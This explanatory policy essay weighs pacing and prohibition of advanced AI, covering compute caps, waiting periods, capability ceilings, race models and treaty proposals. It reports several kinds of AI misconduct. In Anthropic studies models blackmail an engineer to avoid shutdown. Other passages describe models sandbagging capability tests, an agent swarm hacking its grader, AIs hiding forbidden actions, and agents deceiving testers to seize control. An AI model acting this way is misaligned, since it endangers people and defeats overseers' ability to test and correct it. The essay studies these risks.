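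Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military AI. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

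Neither country could check today whether the other was keeping such a promise. An inspector would need access to secret command systems, and the other side could change the software after the inspector left. The words "major" and "involved" also leave room for argument. For example, an officer who approves every strike within two seconds of a computer proposing it is involved in some sense.

A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other is useful even without verification. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick call could help persuade China that the US government hadn't ordered the attack. But each government learns only what the other decides to report, so the channel wouldn't reveal a secret AI project.

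None of the announced measures limits chips, training runs or research, so the verification tools have nothing to check yet. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. In Gan's model, slowing the growth of a follower's compute gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, which should make an agreement easier to keep. But Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. The more of its own chips China makes, the more the United States would depend on Chinese cooperation to count them.

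## Whether regulation can stand in for missing safety techniques

A government can slow AI development without knowing how to make AI safe. It can restrict what AI research depends on, much as a city can limit traffic without knowing how to build a safer car. Most of the detailed proposals involve one of three rules.

| Rule | What it restricts | What an inspector must see | Main ways around it |
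|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | The share of a company's compute that goes to capability research | Records of the work on every chip | Using chips outside the records; labelling capability work as something else |
| Waiting period | The use of a new model in AI research for some weeks or months | When training ended, which models researchers use, and for what | Making many small updates; passing the work to another company |
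| Capability ceiling | The use in AI research of any model above a set level of ability | Tests of models that the company hasn't released | Training a model to underperform; gaining abilities that the test misses |

None of these rules requires anyone to judge whether a model is safe, which is the main difficulty with safety cases.

### Capping the compute for capability research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving compute from capability research to customers and safety research. The company in their example spends about two thirds of its compute on capability research. To enforce a cap, they suggest four steps:

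1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, and with what code or data.
2. Staff and AI systems sort the jobs into capability research and everything else.
3. The company publishes the share that each category takes, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that supposedly don't advance capabilities, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute in this category secretly went to capability research, the sample would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If 2% did, the chance would be 45% per report, and higher over several reports. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capability research.

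Companies could also do research on chips that the logs don't cover, for example by renting them through another firm. The longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* concedes that the basic method couldn't withstand the pressure to cheat during a real slowdown, but argues that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company capped at 15% could use 21% for capability research, 40% more than the law allows.

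Larsen and Dean's definition of capability research causes a different problem, because it includes any work that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. This closes a loophole, but a training method that makes models both safer and more useful would have to compete for the same 15% as ordinary capability research. Companies adopt such methods most readily, so the cap could discourage some of the most practical safety work.

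Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding the need to distinguish safety research from capability research by requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they must publish. A company that used the 25% for capability research would pay the full cost and have to share the results with its competitors. But researchers might then avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models, because publishing the work could reveal trade secrets. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start the safety research minimum at about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

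Companies can also disguise research as serving customers. For example, an outside firm could use a company's model to produce training data and sell it back. Lifland and colleagues would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations.

How much a cap slows research depends on who does the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

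software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Capping capability research at 15% of compute, down from 66%, leaves it with 23% of its original compute. If people do all the research and their number stays the same, progress falls to 51% of its former speed. If AI systems do all of it and run on that same compute, the cap also reduces labour, and progress falls to 23%. In this model, a cap slows progress more as AI takes over the research, which is when supporters most want a slowdown.

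However, a cap on the share of compute doesn't limit the amount. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's takeoff model, 15% of it after about 13 months will equal 66% of the starting total. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead proposes a fixed limit on total research compute, with a progressive tax below that limit, and a separate limit on each training run to make evasion harder.

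### Making companies wait before they use a new model

During the waiting period Amodei describes, a company could sell a new model to customers, but its own researchers would have to keep using an older one to develop the next model. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The rule's effect depends on how fast models improve. If a company builds a new generation every six months, a 60-day wait keeps its researchers about a third of a generation behind. If AI speeds up the work so that a generation takes one month, the same wait keeps them two generations behind. Lifland and colleagues note that people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should mind the rule less, because they expect it to have little effect. Lifland and colleagues like that the public would get new models before a company's own researchers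 do. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals.

Inspectors need to know when a model's training ended and which model each research job uses. They also have to decide what counts as AI research, since the same model might fix both payroll software and AI training code. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period requires the kind of compute records described above. Otherwise a company could run the new model on chips that nobody monitors.

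### Setting a ceiling on capability

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a LessWrong post by elifland and romeo (2026), describes a "freeze" that bars companies from using models above a set level of capability for AI research. The level could rise later. A stricter version would forbid training such models.

A ceiling on capability covers any model that reaches the forbidden level, however little compute it took, so better algorithms don't automatically get around it. But inspectors have to test models that the company hasn't released, and the company may train a model to do badly on those tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks to see whether it suddenly improves, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs of the deception.

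The choice of test matters as much as honesty. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

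A ceiling based on loss alone would have treated Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet as equals. They had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The ceiling would have been stricter on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 than on its o3, because GPT-4.5 had a better loss, even though it scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that such a ceiling would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could create new safety problems.

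### How much time the rules would buy

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much delay several of these measures would cause. They define a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that matches the best people at AI research and fully automates it, and top-expert-dominating AI as AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
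| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's single six-week delay of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

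Larsen and Dean made the estimate for the cap. Lifland made the others, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. His figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day figures assume that the wait applies throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. The six-week delay achieves so little because other research continues.

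Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. These results aren't independent evidence for the other estimates, which come from the same model.

A 60-day wait can cause a delay of more than 60 days because it applies to each new model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) uses a figure of six more generations to reach superintelligence in criticising the 14-day wait as hopelessly short. With six generations, 60-day waits would add 360 days if all research stopped during each wait. The estimated delay is much lower because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

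These forecasts depend on how much progress comes from compute and how much from AI systems improving algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. But its model rules out a runaway improvement in software without more compute, which is what worries many supporters of these rules.

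The delay reduces risk only if researchers learn something useful in the extra time. Even if research is as productive as Gan assumes, a two-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to about 69%. Larsen and Dean say that the year gained from a 15% cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

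### Why compute limits weaken as algorithms improve

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which models a rule covers. A developer knows this figure roughly before training starts, but the dangers may appear only later. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones.

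California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25. In December 2026 Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Most of them therefore fall below California's threshold, although Anthropic's largest models may still exceed it.

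Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of the reliance on the 10^26 threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, even though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

A law would have to keep lowering its threshold as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If that compute falls to a third every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 25 months. If it falls to a sixth, the same drop will take about 15 months. With each lower threshold, the law would cover more developers, including small companies and university laboratories that are harder to inspect.

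Reducing the compute needed for training also makes international agreements harder to verify, because a secret project needs fewer chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls Kaplan's figures really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replies that the most capable Claude models may still have needed more than 10^26 operations. If so, monitoring would catch an attempt to match them, at least until algorithms improve further.

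This also affects newer rules, such as those in SB 27, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026. The bill combines a compute cap with a waiting period from April 2027, but leaves both the cap's percentage and the wait's length blank. The wait starts when a company last changes a model's weights, so frequent small updates would keep restarting it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). They think that, quite optimistically, it could gain about a year.

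They mainly object that both rules exempt models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. They think algorithms probably already improve fast enough for a new model below that limit to beat a larger one from several months earlier. A company could then give its researchers the new small model instead of waiting to use the new large one. Startups could also do AI research with a large developer's newest model, and the results might reach that developer. Independent checks of the companies' compute figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, while Lifland and his colleagues' median forecasts put the superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

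### Whether a law can make companies invent the technique

Slowing AI down leaves it to researchers to find the missing techniques. A law can instead set a standard that no existing product meets and threaten to keep companies out of the market until they meet it. This is called technology-forcing regulation, and the best-known example is the United States' Clean Air Act of 1970.

The 1970 Clean Air Act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides a year later. Carmakers didn't know how to do this in a car they could mass-produce. They also had little reason to find out, since the driver would pay for cleaner exhaust but everyone in the city would benefit. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the big carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, a case they settled. The new law set a penalty of up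 to $10,000 for every car that broke the rules, which was more than most cars cost.

Most American carmakers turned to the catalytic converter, in which metals such as platinum help convert carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead in petrol ruins the metals, so the government also had to make filling stations sell unleaded petrol. By the 1975 model year, most new American cars had a converter. Honda met the original 1975 limits without a converter by redesigning its engine, which made it harder for other companies to insist that the limits were impossible.

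But the government repeatedly postponed the deadlines:

- In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency gave carmakers an extra year, after a court told it to reconsider an earlier refusal. It set weaker interim limits, which were still strict enough to bring converters into use.
- Congress granted another delay in 1974, during the oil crisis.
- The agency granted one more in 1975, because it feared that converters would produce sulphuric acid.
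- In 1977 Congress moved the final hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

So the law did produce the technique, but the final standards arrived at least five years late. Postponements like these can weaken the incentive to do research. Suppose that missing a deadline would cost a company $10 billion, and that $1 billion of research would raise its chance of meeting the deadline by 30 percentage points. The research is worth its cost only if the company thinks the government is at least one-third likely to enforce the deadline. If every company expects the others to fail, they may all expect the government to give in rather than shut down the whole industry. If one company succeeds, the threat to enforce the deadline against the others becomes much more believable.

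A similar law for AI would face harder problems. Engineers had experimented with exhaust catalysts since the 1950s, and mostly had to make them cheap and durable enough for ordinary cars. Nobody has a comparable prototype for aligning superintelligence. A deadline can make companies spend more on alignment research, but it can't guarantee that a working method can be found in time.

Inspectors could measure cars' pollution in grams per mile, but that didn't prevent cheating. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during it. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI company that has to pass a safety test by a deadline would have a strong reason to train its models for the test, and a capable model might recognise the test even if nobody intended it to.

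Postponement is also much more dangerous when the harm is irreversible. Each extra year of dirty cars made people ill, but the next year's cars could still be cleaner. A government that let companies deploy a dangerous AI system while they worked on a solution might not be able to correct the mistake. If it refused to extend the deadline, the standard would amount to a ban on deploying the system.

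Technology-forcing law is therefore more promising for problems that researchers roughly know how to solve. Tamper-resistant compute records, better security for model weights and cheaper monitoring are like the catalytic converter in this respect. Companies have already made some misuse filters much cheaper without a deadline, and a law could push them to do the same for safeguards that customers don't value. It could also push them to develop the inspection tools that compute caps and waiting periods depend on.

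### When regulation reduces safety or isn't needed

Regulators who are unsure what is technically possible may be tempted to start with a weak standard. The backfiring model of Laufer and colleagues shows why this can be worse than no standard. Without regulation, the product in their simple version reaches a safety level of 1.0. A requirement only on the specialist, the company that adapts the model, has the following effects:

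| Safety level required of the specialist | Safety of the product |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 |

Any requirement between 0.75 and 1.0 lowers safety, because the creator leaves all the safety work to the specialist. A weaker requirement has no effect, because the creator would lose too much revenue by relying on it. A law could create the same incentive if it put duties on hospitals and banks that adapt an AI model but none on the model's developer. The compute rules above avoid this problem because they apply to the developers of frontier models.

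Regulation can also be unnecessary. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) studied when a race between AI developers needs it in *To Regulate or Not*. Companies in their model either take precautions or skip them and work s times as fast, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out their gains. If p is the probability of that disaster and a large prize is close, the payoffs per unit of time are approximately:

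- Two careful companies share the prize, so each gets 1/2.
- Two careless companies share it sooner but may lose everything, so each gets s(1 − p)/2.
- A careless company that competes with a careful one gets s(1 − p), and the careful one gets nothing.

In the model, skipping precautions makes development s times as fast. Two careful companies do better than two careless ones when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But companies copy whichever strategy tends to earn more, and carelessness spreads as long as p is less than 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, carelessness spreads when p is below about 0.78, even though two careful companies would do better than two careless ones once p is above about 0.33. Below 0.33, carelessness spreads and two careful companies would not do better. Above 0.78, two careful companies do better and carelessness does not spread.

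| Chance of disaster from skipping precautions | What companies tend to do | What is best for the companies together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Skip precautions | Take precautions |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take precautions |

A rule helps the companies only in the middle range. Below it, forcing them to take precautions would slow a race that benefits them, and above it they are careful anyway. Han and colleagues also find that when the prize is far away, companies are sometimes more cautious than is good for them as a group, so a government might want to encourage risk-taking.

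The conclusion changes a lot if a disaster harms other people. Suppose each disaster also does the public harm worth ten times what the company stood to gain. Precautions are then worthwhile for society whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 3%, but companies behave as before, so the range in which regulation is needed grows from 33–78% to 3–78%. For AI that might kill large numbers of people, leaving companies alone would be justified only if the risk were tiny or they had already become careful.

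### Objections to pacing

Some of the more careful doubts about pacing come from people who might still support it. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will help create viruses that kill most people. He hasn't taken a side on pacing, but his site published an essay by Fist and Khan, of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, warning that a slowdown could delay new medicines and cheap robotic labour. They also think it is unclear whether automated research will speed up AI much. A shortage of compute or data, or diminishing returns to research, might keep progress at its current rate, in which case a strict cap would sacrifice large benefits and prevent little harm.

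Fist and Khan would therefore prepare to pace AI development but not start yet. Governments would first decide which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and at what level. If development reached that level, companies would move their compute and staff into safety research and into spreading existing AI through the economy. Fist and Khan fear that unprepared politicians would respond to a crisis with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres, which would stop useful AI along with dangerous research.

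This is a good argument against improvising, but waiting has drawbacks too. Auditors need time to find the loopholes in compute records, and if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, there may be less than a year left. Requiring the records now and the cap later would answer much of the objection, since the records cost companies far less than a slowdown would. Fist and Khan also call for more transparency about automated research immediately.

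Leicht is more hostile to a complete pause, and calls it a blunder to stop AI development and then resume it later from a worse position. He is more open to pacing, because governments could adjust the speed of development to how well society was coping. But he complains that pacing is so vague that supporters can promise benefits no actual rule would bring, and opponents can attack rules nobody has proposed. The estimates above support part of this complaint, since two policies both called pacing can have effects that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

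Whether developers would resume from a worse position depends partly on how the restriction ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to a burst of progress only if someone suddenly lifts or evades it and developers can then catch up with where they would have been. A compute cap that expired overnight would carry this risk. A company that went from using 15% of its compute for capability research back to 66% would have more than four times as much for that work, plus any improvements it had made to its algorithms in the meantime. Raising the share a few points at a time would prevent such a jump, provided the cap lasted long enough.

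## The case for prohibiting development until it can be done safely

Under compute caps and waiting periods, companies would still build superintelligence eventually, whether or not anyone had learned to make it safe. Some people therefore want governments to prohibit its development until somebody has. Their argument has five premises:

1. Nobody now knows how to make superintelligent AI safe.
2. Tests can't settle in advance whether such a system is safe.
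3. Nobody could reverse a failure.
4. Researchers can develop the missing techniques while the prohibition lasts.
5. Governments can enforce it well enough to leave less risk than the alternatives would.

The first three premises are reasons to think that going ahead is dangerous, and the last two are reasons to think that a prohibition would help. Someone can accept the first three and still think a prohibition would make things worse.

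### Who wants a prohibition, and of what

The best-known demand is a statement of October 2025 that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public clearly supports going ahead (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. According to a comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% of people in a poll opposed developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.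 The statement doesn't say how governments would enforce the ban, which makes it easier for people with different views to sign.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, fills in the mechanism. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has these main provisions:

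- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- Anyone who keeps more than 16 H100 chips (or their equivalent) together must do so in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.
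- Members limit exports of AI chips and the equipment to make them. They answer violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and can go on to disrupt a project that continues.
- A council led by the United States and China runs the agreement, and other powerful states can join it.

These limits would stop much more than superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. MIRI thinks the halt might have to last for decades. It concedes that the political will for this doesn't exist yet and proposes starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures.

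The AI Futures Project wants a deal that allows more development. Its *AI 2040* presents "Plan A", a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A treaty in 2029 holds AI at the level of top human experts until 2035, and a pause follows while researchers refine alignment. Even so, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan. Plan A is therefore a slowdown at first and becomes a prohibition only near the end. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its supporters don't expect to prevent superintelligence forever but want the world to be ready for it.

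Lifland would pause AI research first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate either Plan A or MIRI's agreement. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

### Whether anyone knows how to make it safe

Some of the best recent evidence on the first premise comes from Anthropic, and it is mixed. Anthropic had found that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training the model Claude Sonnet 4 out of this behaviour. The paper averaged the model's results on three tests that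 gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amount of training is measured in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads.

| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well and reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
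| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last method is the most encouraging. In its examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so they look quite unlike the tests. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much training on imitations of the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

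Anthropic used some of the imitation tests to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A company that trained on the test and then reported the result would have hidden the problem without solving most of it.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models can learn different values from identical examples of good behaviour, depending on which description of their intended character they read beforehand. Developers can use this to improve how training carries over to new situations, but it also means that good examples alone don't determine what a model learns from them.

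Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The newest models are harder to monitor because they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

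The first premise is well supported as a description of the present. Kutasov and colleagues themselves call aligning superintelligent models an unsolved problem. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's smaller models, and they say their audits can't rule out that Claude would choose a catastrophic action in some situations. MIRI adds that companies still can't reliably stop users from getting round a model's safeguards, which should be much easier than aligning a superintelligent model.

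But the premise describes only what people know today. Companies have never had a proven way to align their next model before they started work on it. Amodei expects the methods to improve along with the models, so he can accept the premise and still support continued development. Supporters of a prohibition therefore also have to argue that learning to align models while developing them is too dangerous.

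### Whether tests could settle the question

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes that argument about one kind of system, an agent that plans far ahead. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, were among the five who wrote it. If an agent is trained to collect as much reward as possible over a long time and is capable enough, its best plan may be to seize control of whatever supplies the reward and prevent people from taking it back. Deceiving people would help it do this, as would behaving well until it had a real chance of success.

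If testers give the agent no real opportunity to escape their control, it gains nothing by trying, so they learn little from its good behaviour. If the opportunity is real, a failed test is the disaster they wanted to prevent. A more convincing fake opportunity helps only while the agent can't tell that it's fake. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments shouldn't permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

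The argument is strongest for agents that pursue reward over long periods, and it isn't clear that today's models do. The swarm in the Hugging Face incident did try to hack the system that graded its work, which is a crude version of the same plan. It was easy to catch, but a more capable agent might wait until it was less likely to be caught.

Researchers might escape the dilemma in two ways. They could look inside a model for signs of a plan, without giving it a chance to carry the plan out. Lindsey's team now works on this, partly because it no longer trusts that reading what models write will be enough. Researchers could also test weaker agents that couldn't succeed even if they tried, and infer how stronger ones would behave. That works only if a model's inclinations don't change as its abilities grow, and the Anthropic experiments give mixed evidence on whether inclinations carry over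 even between situations.

The choice between regulating superintelligence and prohibiting it depends largely on whether inspectors can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. If good tests existed, a government could approve the systems that passed and block the others. Without such tests, a prohibition makes more sense.

### Whether anyone could reverse a failure

With most technologies, people learn from accidents. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could lead to an irreversible loss of human control, which would leave nobody able to learn from the mistake. MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. On this view, prohibition can be justified even if the premises about danger are uncertain, as long as they are likely enough.

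Delay also leads to deaths that safe AI might have prevented, and Carlsmith tries to weigh these against the reduction in risk from AI. He starts with an idealised world in which governments can slow AI down and speed it up again without side effects. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of waiting must lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on whether one counts the deaths or the risk of other catastrophes.

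Bostrom's calculation used a death rate of 2.5% a year, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. The table applies all three rates to the earlier example, where superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone if launched now.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best delay at 2.5% a year (Bostrom) | Best delay at 0.75% a year (deaths of individuals) | Best delay at 0.1% a year (other existential catastrophes) |
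|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 9 years | 46 years |
| 30% | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

The choice of rate hardly affects how long a halt should last when research is fast, and a few years are enough, but the length depends almost entirely on the rate when research is slow. MIRI expects alignment to be hard and cares most about extinction, which corresponds to the top right of the table. Its proposal for a halt that could last decades is reasonable on those assumptions.

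Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations and concludes that an idealised world would probably hold back for at least several years. But he objects to advocates who want restraint even when the risk from AI is 1% or less, or who would lift it only after something like a formal proof of safety. If the risk is 1% and research removes 5% of it a year, waiting a year lowers it by 0.05 percentage points, less than the 0.1% chance of another catastrophe in that year. Other dangers could also grow during a pause, for example if weaker AI made biological weapons easier to build.

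A prohibition might be hard to reverse. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident as a temporary measure that governments later extended. The economist Robin Hanson has a similar worry about pausing big changes, writing that past societies have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". If safe superintelligence would be as valuable as its supporters hope, never building it would be an enormous loss too. Carlsmith agrees that this would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that anyone could enforce a ban for that long.

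The fear that a prohibition would last forever partly conflicts with the fear that it would soon collapse. Both fears would be justified if law-abiding countries kept the ban indefinitely while others ignored it, which would be worse than either outcome alone.

### Whether researchers can find the techniques during a ban

Unlike a permanent ban, a ban "until it can be done safely" needs the fourth premise. If that premise is false, the ban either never ends or ends with the danger unchanged.

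Under MIRI's agreement, researchers could keep studying existing models but couldn't train stronger ones to check whether their methods still worked. The limits on research could also restrict safety work. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs use only approved methods, so a new alignment method would need approval first. Much alignment research also makes models more capable. MIRI wants the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, but someone would have to exempt safety research without also allowing capability research.

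Hanson doubts that extra time would produce much. He writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that there is little reason to think we are close to dramatic gains in controlling AI. One reader replied that haste makes companies careless with the safety methods they already have, and attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to foolish mistakes. If the reader is right, extra time would be useful even without a breakthrough. This supports slowing down more than prohibition, because companies can stop making careless mistakes without solving the alignment of superintelligence.

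People who accept that research would take a long time disagree about who should do it. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow, so the work will need a lot of help from AI, and any system of restraint should allow for that. There are early signs that AI can do this work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude, working autonomously, trained models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception and flattery. But Anthropic's experience with Sonnet 4.5 shows that better test results can mean little.

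MIRI's draft agreement calls relying on automated research an irresponsible gamble. The first AI systems that can do the research may not solve the hard problems quickly, and systems that can may already be too dangerous to use. Either way, people would have to trust an AI system's work on alignment before anyone had aligned that system. MIRI accepts that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it would still plan for a long one because world leaders could shorten it later if the problem turned out to be easy.

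Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two well-known advocates of a ban, would use the time to make people more intelligent and have those people work on alignment. Carlsmith expects enhancing human intelligence to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains. Copying human brains onto computers could provide many fast researchers, but he thinks the technology is still far away and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

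Plan A avoids some of these problems by letting AI reach the level of top human experts before the full pause. Researchers could then study much stronger systems and use them in their work. But the world would have to live for years with systems only slightly weaker than the forbidden ones, so anyone who broke the agreement would have less work left to do.

### Whether a prohibition would beat the alternatives

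A prohibition doesn't have to be perfect. It has to leave less risk than whatever would happen without it, and this depends on what happens if it fails. Suppose that racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, a moderate slowdown 15%, and a ban that holds 5%. If the ban breaks down, the risk may be higher than in an open race, because a secret project has nobody to check its work. With these made-up numbers, the ban has to hold with at least the following probabilities to be the better choice:

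| Risk if the ban breaks down | To beat racing | To beat a moderate slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Any chance is enough | 50% |
| 40% | 43% | 71% |
| 60% | 64% | 82% |

Many arguments for prohibition compare it only with racing. It is harder to argue that prohibition is better than a moderate slowdown, because a slowdown already removes some of the risk and less is lost if somebody cheats.

Chips are the easiest thing to control. If an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, a group of 16 needs about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24. People could therefore easily hide runs that are supposed to be monitored, but they would struggle to hide much larger ones.

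Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they do other compute thresholds. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a legal training run could produce a model that would take about 8 × 10^25 operations to train today. A single invention can also save years. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. MIRI says restricting research is normally a bad idea but considers it necessary here.

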